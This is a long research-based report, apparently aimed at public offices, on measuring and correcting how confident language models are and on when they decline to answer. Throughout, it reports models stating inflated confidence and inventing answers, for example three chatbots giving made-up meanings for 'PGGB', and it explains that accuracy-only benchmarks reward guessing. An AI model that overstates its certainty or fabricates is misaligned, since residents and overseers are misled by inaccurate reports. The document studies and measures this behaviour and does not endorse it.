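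Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, covering trivia, life sciences, search queries and arithmetic word problems. The models were open, with 7 to 70 billion weights. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.687 for a program trained to predict errors from the models' internal activity. The trained program did even worse when the test questions came from a different set than its training questions.

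Paragraphs are harder to compare because two correct replies may mention different things. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and collected three new answers to every question. They averaged the entropy of the answers over the questions for each claim. This found false claims better than asking the model whether a claim was likely to be true, but a long reply can require dozens of extra model calls.

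The method detects wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning that another run might give a different one. If all ten answers repeat the same error, the entropy is 0 and the method does not detect it. Farquhar and colleagues say that the method does not help with consistent mistakes, such as those learned from false training text. Retrieving an outdated page could also cause such mistakes.

Ten samples can also miss a real alternative. If the model gives "42 days" only 5% of the time, that answer has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of never appearing in ten samples. Grouping the answers can also overstate uncertainty. In one of the paper's examples, the program treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about a launch date, and so reported uncertainty when the answers didn't meaningfully differ.

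Like a stated percentage, the entropy does not show why a model is uncertain. An assistant that correctly explained the conflict between the two official pages in all ten answers would score 0, and so would one that repeated the same mistake ten times. A low score is therefore no substitute for checking the answer against the official pages.

### The argument that stated confidence is only generated text

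A model produces a figure such as "85% sure" by the same process as the answer beside it. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, argue that this makes the figure a poor guide to accuracy. Training on human writing teaches a model "how people express confidence, not how often they are right". In their view, nothing in this training ties a model's stated confidence to its own accuracy, so even a larger model would need calibration from outside, for instance by rescaling its figures against answers marked right or wrong. All three work for Duo Dimensio, a company that builds the kind of system they recommend instead.

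A model's stated confidence is generated text, but that alone doesn't make it uninformative. The answer is generated text too, and it can be right because of what training stored in the weights. The stated number would be uninformative only if it didn't depend on any internal sign of whether the answer is right, which researchers can test on models whose weights are available.

Kumaran and colleagues looked for the point at which a model forms its confidence. They gave Gemma a question and an answer it had produced earlier, followed by a request to rate the answer. The internal activity at the line break just after the answer, before the model had processed the request, already determined much of the rating. When the researchers replaced this activity with that from a low-confidence question, the stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same. Swapping activity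 between two high-confidence questions had no such effect. Word probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activity at the line break explained 38%.

The same pattern appeared in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and broadly in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. So these models work out their confidence at least partly before anyone asks for it, and the number they give reflects more than how fluent the answer was. But this richer signal isn't necessarily more accurate, since the plain word probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better on the trivia questions.

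Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked why the confidence a model states differs from its accuracy. They studied three models with 7 to 8 billion weights (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral) on four question sets. They measured each model's success rate over 50 attempts at each question, then trained a probe, a simple weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, to predict that rate before the model began to answer. In Qwen2.5, the prediction correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80, so the model contained usable information about its chances of success.

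A second probe predicted the stated confidence. Each probe defines a direction in the space of the model's internal numbers. Cosine similarity compares two directions, where 1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite. In Qwen2.5, the similarity between the accuracy direction and the confidence direction stayed below 0.04 in every layer. This suggests that the model computes the two largely separately. It does not prove that the stated confidence carries no information about accuracy, because two quantities can rise and fall together even when their directions are unrelated.

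The form of the request also mattered. Miao and Ungar calculated the confidence direction another way, by subtracting the average activity for low-confidence cases from the average for high-confidence cases, and did the same for accuracy. The similarity between the two directions was as high as 0.26 when the model only rated its chances, but as low as −0.63 when it had to rate its chances and solve the problem in one reply. Testers who ask for an answer and a percentage together could try two separate requests, though this result comes from small models.

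Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced inflated confidence ratings to particular parts of the network. They used the 3-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. For confident wrong answers, the researchers substituted the correct answer, kept everything else the same, and tracked which components changed the model's preference for high numbers. A small group of components in the middle and later layers accounted for most of the change, and the group was largely the same for all three question sets. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the preference.

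One control experiment supports the sceptics. A model had answered that Henry Feilden was an architect, when he was a politician. Across questions like this, replacing the model's answer with another plausible wrong one (here, "priest") lowered the preference for high confidence numbers almost as much as replacing it with the correct one, and identified the same ten components. These components respond to whether the answer is the one the model chose, and hardly at all to whether it is correct.

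Both teams then tried to correct the model's stated confidence by steering, which means adding to or subtracting from the model's internal activity while it runs. Miao and Ungar pushed each stated figure towards the accuracy probe's estimate. Zhao and colleagues weakened the signal that inflates stated confidence in ten components. MATH contains competition maths problems, PopQA and NQ-Open contain factual questions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

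| Correction | Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering towards the probe's estimate | Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| | Mistral 7B | MATH | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 0.360 | 0.107 |
| Steering ten components | Qwen2.5 3B | PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 |
| | Qwen2.5 3B | MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 |
| | Qwen2.5 3B | NQ-Open | 0.551 | 0.103 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | PopQA | 0.570 | 0.020 |
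| | Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 0.171 | 0.074 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | NQ-Open | 0.507 | 0.088 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | PopQA | 0.647 | 0.068 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | NQ-Open | 0.626 | 0.109 |

These gains are large, but they somewhat overstate how well the methods work. Each confidence figure in the MATH results is an average over 50 runs, compared with the model's success rate over 50 attempts, so the confidence from a single reply would match less closely. For the ten components, the table gives the best result from several steering strengths, chosen on the same questions used to compute the score.

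ECE can also fall while the confidence figures become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. For Llama 3.2 on PopQA, increasing the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 cut ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but raised the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The answers had not changed, so neither had the base-rate term in Murphy's decomposition, and the higher Brier score must have come from worse separation.

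Rescaling a model's stated confidence often works better than steering. Zhao and colleagues compared steering with Platt scaling, which uses questions with known answers to fit a simple curve that maps stated confidence to observed accuracy. Platt scaling had the lower expected calibration error (ECE) in all four comparisons, for example 0.016 against 0.103 for Qwen2.5 3B on NQ-Open. It also doesn't require access to the model's weights.

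The claim that stated confidence is only generated text is therefore too strong for the models tested, because their confidence figures depend on an internal state that forms with the answer and partly tracks its quality. Vandeventer and colleagues' view of the remedy is better supported, because every correction here relied on outside calibration, using questions with known answers. The evidence comes from open models with at most 27 billion weights, and much larger commercial models may work differently.

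### Phrases of doubt

Residents are more likely to read "probably" than "72%". Faithful expression means that such wording matches the model's own uncertainty. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured it in 16 models on ten question sets. A judge model split each answer into claims and rated how decisively the answer put each one, from 0 to 1. The researchers then sampled 20 more answers and calculated the share that supported each claim. For an answer with N claims,

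F = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |decisiveness − support|

Suppose that 60% of the repeated answers support a 28-day limit. "The limit is 28 days", with a decisiveness of 1, scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the judge rates "The limit is probably 28 days" at 0.7, that version scores 0.9. It would still score 0.9 if the true limit were 42 days, because the measure compares wording with the model's consistency, not with the facts.

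The overall score averages F across levels of support, weighting each level equally, from claims supported by almost none of the repeated answers to claims supported by all of them. A model that always writes with complete certainty would therefore score about 0.5. Without special instructions, the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, and many hardly hedged. Telling them to express uncertainty raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62 when the best of four instructions was used for each question set, though no single wording was consistently best.

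MetaFaith adds a longer standing instruction written by another language model. The instruction describes the assistant as highly aware of its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedged language. On PopQA, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.57 with a simple instruction and 0.75 with MetaFaith, and Llama 3.1 70B rose from 0.53 to between 0.72 and 0.74. With the examples alone, both models scored about 0.69, so the examples account for most of the gain. Accuracy changed little, and human raters preferred the new answers 83% of the time.

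Techniques for aligning confidence with the facts did not reliably help. One technique, which asks the model to list facts and reflect on them before answering, cut GPT-4o-mini's score on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.21. A buyer therefore has to test the wording separately from the percentages. The problem persists in more recent models. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that the best current models typically score 0.5 to 0.7.

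A phrase could still be useful if a model used it consistently, even in an unusual sense. If answers with "fairly certain" were right 70% of the time in every subject, an office could read the phrase as a 70% chance of being right. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested for this consistency in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, using seven models and seven question sets, including law, medicine and arithmetic. They recorded how often answers containing each phrase were right, then used that figure to predict accuracy on new questions.

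The average calibration error was 8.2 points on new questions from the same set and 17.7 points on questions from a different set. GPT-4o did better than average, with an error of 11.8 points across sets. Asking for numbers gave an error of 16.6 points. Even the order of the phrases by accuracy changed between sets, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order every time. How often answers with a given phrase were correct depended mostly on the difficulty of the subject. An office that measured what "fairly certain" means for housing questions would therefore have to measure it again for tax questions.

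### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long chains of steps, which gives them more room to express doubt. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the doubt they express matches their confidence. The study covered seven models, including some pairs with and without reasoning training, and five question sets, including legal problems from LegalBench. It compared how decisively each step was worded with three estimates of the model's confidence, based on internal activity, word probabilities, and ten fresh continuations of the reasoning up to that point.

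Reasoning training alone did not make the wording more faithful, and the MetaFaith instructions that helped ordinary models mostly did not help reasoning models. The three estimates also differed for the same text. For QwQ-32B on Humanity's Last Exam, average confidence was 0.82 from internal activity, 0.70 from repeated continuations and 0.61 from word probabilities. Whether a tester judges a model's wording "faithful" therefore depends on which estimate they use. The model answered 11% of those questions correctly, though confidence in single steps need not equal the chance of a correct final answer.

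Tao and colleagues got a more favourable result with GPT-5, whose hedges matched the correctness of its final answers better when it reasoned at length than when it answered almost immediately. Both findings can be true, because extra reasoning can improve how the final answer expresses doubt while the steps before it remain poorly worded. Residents usually see only the final answer, so an office should test that first.

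### Choosing for closed and open models

With a closed commercial model, an office usually sees only the text of the answers. It can ask the model to state its confidence as a number or to hedge in words, and the better choice varies by model. Tao and colleagues tried both on SimpleQA, using a small program trained on human ratings to turn hedges into numbers. For Claude Sonnet 4, hedged wording had an AUROC of 0.82, while stated numbers had 0.49, which is no better than chance. For GPT-5, wording had 0.53 and numbers 0.72. Refusals counted as zero confidence, so Claude's high score for wording may come partly from declining questions it would have got wrong. Newer models have replaced both, and an office would need to repeat the comparison on its own enquiries, then use the marked answers to rescale the better signal.

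Sampling repeated answers is worth the extra computation where a mistake could lose someone money. For GPT-5 mini, this method gave the lowest ECE on all three of Tao and colleagues' question sets (0.26, 0.13 and 0.11, against 0.29, 0.32 and 0.33 for stated numbers). Stated numbers were better at ranking answers on SimpleQA, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.73. An office could therefore ask for a number every time and sample nine more answers only when the number is low or the question concerns a payment.

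If the model has open weights, word probabilities are the natural method to try first. On all three sets, they had the highest AUROC of the six methods tested for Qwen3-235B, a large open model. Their AUROC on SimpleQA was 0.78, compared with 0.53 for stated numbers. Their ECE was above 0.43 on every set, so they also need rescaling before anyone reads them as percentages. A probe becomes worth trying once staff have marked a large number of real enquiries. The office could use the probe's estimate directly, without steering the model to state it. The office would need to retest the probe whenever the benefit rules or the type of enquiry changed, and retrain it whenever the model was replaced.

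## Confident fabrication and when a system should decline to answer

An office with a usable estimate of confidence still has to choose the confidence level below which the system should decline to answer. Models often answer when they should not. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained or asked for more context.

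Research from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. It traces fabrication to pre-training, which produces false statements even from true text, and to tests that give a model no credit for declining to answer.

### Why imitating true text still produces errors

False statements in the training text can obviously cause false answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model would make errors even if every training text were true. They compare writing valid text with the simpler task of judging whether a given text is valid. The proof has four steps:

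1. Split all plausible texts into a valid set V and a set of errors E. The sizes of the sets are |V| and |E|.
2. Set a test of judgement. Half the examples are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random.
3. Turn the language model into a judge. It accepts a text if the model would write it with a probability above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise.
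4. Compare the judge's mistakes with the model's own errors in writing.

The result is

share of errors in writing ≥ 2 × share of errors in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the gap between how often the model writes texts above the cut-off and how often such texts occur in training. If judging is hard, writing must go wrong about twice as often.

The factor of two comes from the cut-off. Each false text the judge accepts adds 1/(2|E|) to its error rate in the test, but the model writes that text with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. The judge rejects a valid text when the model gives it a probability of at most 1/|E|. If δ is small, the model puts about as much total probability below the cut-off as the training text does. Valid texts can account for only a little of the model's probability there, so errors must account for the rest.

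Suppose a model has no information about one person's birthday but always gives a date. One date is right and 364 are wrong, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. This is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date and is wrong on the valid half of the test. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0 = 99.73%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.73%.

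Kalai and colleagues describe δ as a weak form of calibration. It concerns how often the model writes certain texts, not the confidence it states. They expect δ to be small after pre-training, because otherwise scaling some probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions, and training already makes such improvements.

### Facts that appear once in training

A model can learn spelling and grammar from examples because they follow patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can only guess one that is missing from its training data. The share of facts that appear exactly once in that data indicates how often the model will have to guess.

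The reasoning comes from a method devised by the mathematician Alan Turing. Suppose a benefits office logs 100 enquiries, and 20 of them concern a topic that occurs only once in the log. About 20% of future enquiries will probably concern topics that are not in the log. In the same way, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear once, about 20% of similar questions will concern birthdays that never appeared. A model that memorised everything in that data, including the facts that appeared once, would still have to guess the answers to those questions.

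For such facts, with a probability of at least 99%,

share of errors ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. With s = 20%, m = 364, δ = 0 and 100 million examples, the minimum is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5% = 18%. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is 90% and the formula gives no useful minimum.

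The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also describes a model that comes close to this minimum. It memorises every fact in its training data and spreads its guesses evenly over the possible answers to everything else. In the case with 100 million examples, its error rate would be at most 20.1%.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the training text contains no false statements and that users' questions match those in the training data in kind and frequency. They also assume that each question has one right answer, which is random, unrelated to any other fact, and can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the training data contains falsehoods, when users' questions differ from it, or when a fact has several wordings. But real facts are often related, so a model can do better than a random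 guess. For example, the absence limit for one benefit may resemble the limits for others. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments largely confirmed the link between fabrication and facts that appear only once in the training data.

Rarity cannot explain every fabrication. Books and papers usually appear many times in training data, for example in reading lists and on their writers' own pages, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Models also miscount the letters in words because they process text in larger pieces.

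### Why fabrication is not inevitable

The minimum applies to a model that imitates its training text. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would never fabricate. Developers can also train a model to decline when it lacks a fact. Such a model would write "I don't know" far more often than its training text does, so δ would be large and the formula would no longer imply that the model must make errors. This is why Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models, which are trained to behave as people want, "should be poorly calibrated" in this special sense. A model can decline to guess a birthday and still state accurate confidence percentages for the questions it answers.

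A system that uses the confidence estimates in the previous two sections to avoid most fabrication will also withhold some right answers. Most of those estimates had an AUROC of around 0.7 or 0.8, so they separate right answers from wrong ones only imperfectly.

### Why accuracy-only tests reward guessing

Developers compare models by their test scores, and most well-known tests count only right answers. Declining to answer earns nothing on such a test, so a guess with any chance of being right does better on average. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even there, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 out of 10, while an answer containing factual errors could score 5 or 6.

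The effect appears in their comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. Each model received every question twice, first without further instructions and then with an instruction to make a best guess when unsure.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
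| GPT-5 mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

o4-mini would rank above GPT-5 mini by accuracy on the ordinary questions, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models had to guess, GPT-5 mini was slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy on the ordinary questions did not reflect less knowledge.

A good calibration score does not show that a model avoids fabrication. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that fabricated every answer would have zero calibration error if it attached 0% confidence to each one. A user who overlooked the percentages would still receive only false answers.

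### The answering threshold

A test can remove the reward for guessing by making errors cost something. Suppose that a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −L. An answer with a probability q of being right has an expected score of

q × 1 − (1 − q) × L

This is above zero only if q(1 + L) > L, so the system should answer only when

q > L/(1 + L)

With no penalty for wrong answers, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, so the system should always answer. A penalty of 1 raises the threshold to 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75% and a penalty of 9 to 90%. A tester can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for declining. If "I don't know" earns 75% of the credit for a right answer and a wrong answer earns nothing, the system should guess only when its guess is more than 75% likely to be right.

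The penalty for a wrong answer should reflect the harm it causes. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up meaning for an acronym with a made-up capacity limit for a lift, which could be dangerous. Suppose that, at a benefits office, a right answer saves a resident one hour on the telephone and a wrong one takes six hours to correct. The penalty L is then 6, and the confidence threshold for answering is 6/7, or 85.7%. The threshold for a question about opening hours would be much lower.

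The 100-answer example from the section on scoring shows how the penalty changes the best policy. The system was right on 48 of the 60 answers it gave with 90% stated confidence, and on 24 of the 40 it gave with 60% stated confidence.

| Penalty L | Threshold | Answer all 100 | Answer only the 60 confident ones | Decline all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 72 | 48 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 44 | 36 | 0 |
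| 3 | 75% | −12 | 12 | 0 |
| 6 | 85.7% | −96 | −24 | 0 |

At L = 3, the threshold separates the two groups correctly, because the 60 confident answers gain points overall (48 − 3 × 12 = +12) and the other 40 lose points (24 − 3 × 16 = −24). Answering all 100 questions gives −12.

At L = 6, overconfidence leads the system to answer when it should decline. Its stated 90% is above the threshold of 85.7%, so it answers those 60 questions. If 90% of the answers were right, they would score 54 − 6 × 6 = +18, but only 80% are right, so they score 48 − 6 × 12 = −24. Declining every question would have been better. If the office had first used marked answers to relabel "90%" as "80%", the system would have declined.

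The score of +12 at L = 3 is also uncertain, because with 60 answers and 80% accuracy, chance alone typically moves it by about 12 points in either direction. An office should mark more answers before relying on a threshold so close to the measured accuracy.

### Four models with a stated penalty

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether a simple method of reducing fabrication would look worthwhile under different scoring rules. In February 2026 they ran SimpleQA on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all at default settings. Each model answered every question twice, independently, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer; otherwise it declined.

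Like semantic entropy, this catches only errors that vary from one attempt to the next. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes a chatbot that gave three different titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, all wrong.

The table shows results per 100 questions. The numbers of wrong answers are for questions that did not mention a penalty, and were calculated here from the published scores. The last column shows right answers minus wrong ones when the question stated a scoring rule equivalent to L = 1.

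| Model | Right, without → with the check | Wrong, without → with the check | Score with L = 1 stated, without → with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 14 → 17 |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude. It improved all four models' scores under the stated penalty, but it also lowered their accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it.

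Even without the check, stating the penalty rule in the question raised GPT-5's score at L = 1 from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. An office can do the same with almost no effort by adding the rule to the assistant's standing instructions, though it should verify the effect on its own questions.

The models also declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right at L = 3, and fewer than 90% at L = 9. The check improved the scores at both penalties.

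Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which adds stated penalties to the main tests that developers already use, because many accuracy scores can easily outweigh a separate test of fabrication. The experiment supports this proposal, with one qualification. The check also improved accuracy when there was no penalty, but that gain shows the value of a second attempt rather than of abstention, because the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining.

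Ordinary users seldom state a penalty for wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that declines well when the penalty is stated may still guess in normal conversation. The scoring also has no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 28 days". The experiment does not measure how much developers rely on accuracy scores when choosing which model to release.

### AA-Omniscience and its current leaders

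In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test that penalises wrong guesses. They work with Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a language model used academic and industry sources to generate the original 6,000 questions, which covered six fields, including law, health and business. For version 1.1, released in October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public, revised ambiguous or faulty ones, and added new ones. This version has 3,000 open-answer questions.

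Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three figures:

- **Accuracy** = right answers ÷ all questions.
- **Net score** = right answers − wrong answers, per 100 questions. This is the threshold rule with L = 1, and declining costs nothing.
- **Hallucination rate** = wrong answers ÷ all responses that were not right. The denominator includes wrong answers, partial answers and questions the model declined.

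Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The difference between them means it gives about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21 questions it didn't answer correctly, which is about 12/21, or 57%.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%, at its medium reasoning setting. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, misreads this as hallucinating "4.2% of the time". The 4.2% is the share of wrong answers among the responses that were not correct. Voss lists the model among those with an accuracy of at least 45%, so at most 55 of every 100 responses were not correct, and at most 2.3 of every 100 were wrong answers.

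At the high setting, Carbon has 58% accuracy and a rate of 11%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Applied to the 42 questions per 100 that it doesn't answer correctly, that rate implies 0.11 × 42 = 4.6 wrong answers. The table compares Carbon with three other models. Its figures for wrong answers, for declined or partial answers, and for Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy are calculated here from the published scores.

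| Model and setting | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 4.6 | 37 | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% |

Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus but gives fewer wrong answers. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions a system either gets wrong or declines. Fable's rate is high mainly because it gets so many questions right, which leaves few in the denominator. Suppose a system gets 50 questions right and 25 wrong, and declines 25. Its rate is 25/50, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to all the questions it declined, it has 75 right and still has 25 wrong, so its rate doubles to 100% even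 though it helps more people and makes no more errors.

The rate can also be low for a model that answers very few questions correctly. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about 1 billion weights, had the lowest rate on an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1%. A program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The rate is useful for measuring how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one. But an office that wants to know how many residents will receive false information needs the number of wrong answers per 100 questions.

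This flaw also affects the company's main ranking. Accuracy contributes 10% of its Intelligence Index, and one minus the hallucination rate contributes 5%. If Fable correctly answered one more question per 100 instead of declining it, the gain in accuracy would add 0.10 points to the index. But its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, which would subtract 0.14 points, so the index would fall slightly.

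The best model for an office depends on how much harm errors do. The next table applies three different penalties for errors to the same results, assuming that each model would answer the same questions whatever the penalty.

| Model and setting | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 67 | 43 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 48 | 13 | −39 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 54 | 44 | 30 |
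| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 46 | 42 | 36 |

Fable is clearly ahead if each error cancels out one right answer. At L = 3, it ties with the two Gemini models, within the rounding of the published figures. At L = 6, the most cautious model, Argon, does best. Fable could do better at high penalties if an instruction made it withhold its least certain answers, but the table cannot show by how much.

A single net score can also hide how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining. On the original test, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported net scores of 42 for Argon and 43 for GPT-6 Astra. Argon answered 50% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 15% of the rest, or about 7.5 wrong answers per 100 questions. Astra answered 63% correctly and gave wrong answers to 51% of the rest, or about 19 per 100.

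Small changes in a test or a setting can matter as much as the choice of model. Argon's rate was 15% on the original questions and 4% on the revised ones. Carbon's was 4% at medium reasoning and 11% at high. Rates are therefore comparable only within the same version of the test, and an office should test the exact setting it plans to use.

Models have improved a great deal on this test since Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025. The best models then scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave about as many wrong answers as right ones.

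### Questions that have no answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience has a right answer, so a model with enough knowledge would never need to decline. Other questions have no answer that anyone could find. Kalai and colleagues mention birthdays that no source lists. They also cite a social bias test in which a model reads about a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing and is asked which of them probably planted the bomb. The right response is that the description doesn't give enough information to tell.

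Other questions contain a mistake. A resident might ask for the closing date for the second payment of the invented heating allowance, which has only one payment. The assistant should say there is only one payment, because any date would be a fabrication and "I don't know the date" would leave the mistake uncorrected.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions. Some had unknown answers, false premises or missing details, and others depended on outdated information. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Additional training in reasoning made models 24% less likely to abstain on average, even in mathematics and science, where that training usually helps. This fits the argument about incentives, because a model trained only on solvable problems gets no reward for recognising an unsolvable one. A carefully worded standing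 instruction made the models abstain more often, but did not solve the problem.

All these models have successors, and the AA-Omniscience results show that abstention can improve quickly on questions that have answers. The results are weaker evidence about how models handle false premises, since a model can be good at recognising gaps in its own knowledge and still accept a mistake in the user's question.

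Some newer tests give the model an explicit option to decline. The Decision Index from Artificial Analysis, for example, includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with this option. This makes marking easy, but it also reminds the model that declining is allowed, which a resident's question does not do.

### The cost of declining too often

The threshold formula treats declining as free. For a resident who then has to queue at an office or gives up on a claim, it is not. If declining costs c points, the system should answer when q − L(1 − q) > −c, which gives

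q > (L − c)/(1 + L)

With L = 3 and c = 1, the threshold falls from 75% to 50%, so in the 100-answer example, the 40 answers at 60% confidence are worth giving. Answering everything still scores −12, but answering only the other 60 questions scores 12 − 40 = −28.

An office can test whether a system declines too readily by making it answer the questions it declined and marking the results. The SimpleQA figures for GPT-5 mini allow a rough version of this test. When the model had to guess, it declined about 62 fewer questions per 100 and gave about 6 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones. Only about 9% of the answers it had withheld were right, so declining was the better choice under almost any penalty for wrong answers.

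The consistency check was less precise. Of the answers it withheld, about 19% were right for GPT-5, 23% for Claude Opus 4.5, 29% for Grok 4 and 34% for Gemini 3 Pro. Withholding them was still sensible at L = 1, where the threshold is 50%. If errors did little harm, withholding answers with a one-in-three chance of being right might be too cautious.

SimpleQA is unusually hard, so these shares could be much higher for everyday enquiries. An office should include plenty of easy questions in its own test, count how many the assistant declines, and count partial answers separately. An assistant that cannot find the amount of the invented allowance may still be able to explain how to apply, and declining the whole enquiry would withhold that help.

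### How far retrieval reduces fabrication

Retrieval helps with rare facts because the model can find and read a rule that appeared once in its training data, or never, instead of having to recall it. Kalai and colleagues count retrieval among the effective ways to reduce fabrication, but note that fabrication persists even in the most advanced models. Some questions have no answer in any document, and scoring that gives credit only for right answers still rewards guessing on those.

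The remaining errors tend to come from enquiries where the search failed, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose an assistant receives 100 enquiries and its search finds the right passage for 90 of them. The model misreads two of those passages and answers the other 88 enquiries correctly. For the ten enquiries without a useful passage, it answers from memory and gets three right and seven wrong. Those ten enquiries therefore account for seven of its nine errors. If it declined whenever the passages did not contain the answer, it would make two errors instead of nine, but it would also lose the three right answers.

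Results from commercial products support this caution. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search collections of legal documents before answering. The tools fabricated less often than GPT-4 did on its own, but each still gave a false answer, or cited a source that did not support its answer, for between 17% and 33% of the questions. This shows that a product can search reliable documents and still fabricate, but the figures are a poor forecast for a current assistant, because lawyers' questions are harder than most enquiries to a benefits office and newer models read documents better.

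AA-Omniscience is little help in choosing a model for this work, because it tests how much a model can recall. Argon answered fewer than half the questions correctly, but that would matter less if the office supplied the documents, and its readiness to decline could be an advantage when the search failed. An office can test whether an assistant declines in that situation by taking enquiries that the assistant answers correctly, removing the relevant pages from the document collection, and asking again. Any specific answer the assistant still gives must come from memory, a guess or some other page, and staff can count how many are wrong.

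## Training models to report doubt

Developers can also change how they train a model instead of correcting its confidence afterwards. Interest in this approach grew after OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which showed that the model was well calibrated after pre-training but less so after training on human feedback. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite the report as evidence that such training can harm calibration even when accuracy improves.

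### Why the usual rewards do not encourage doubt

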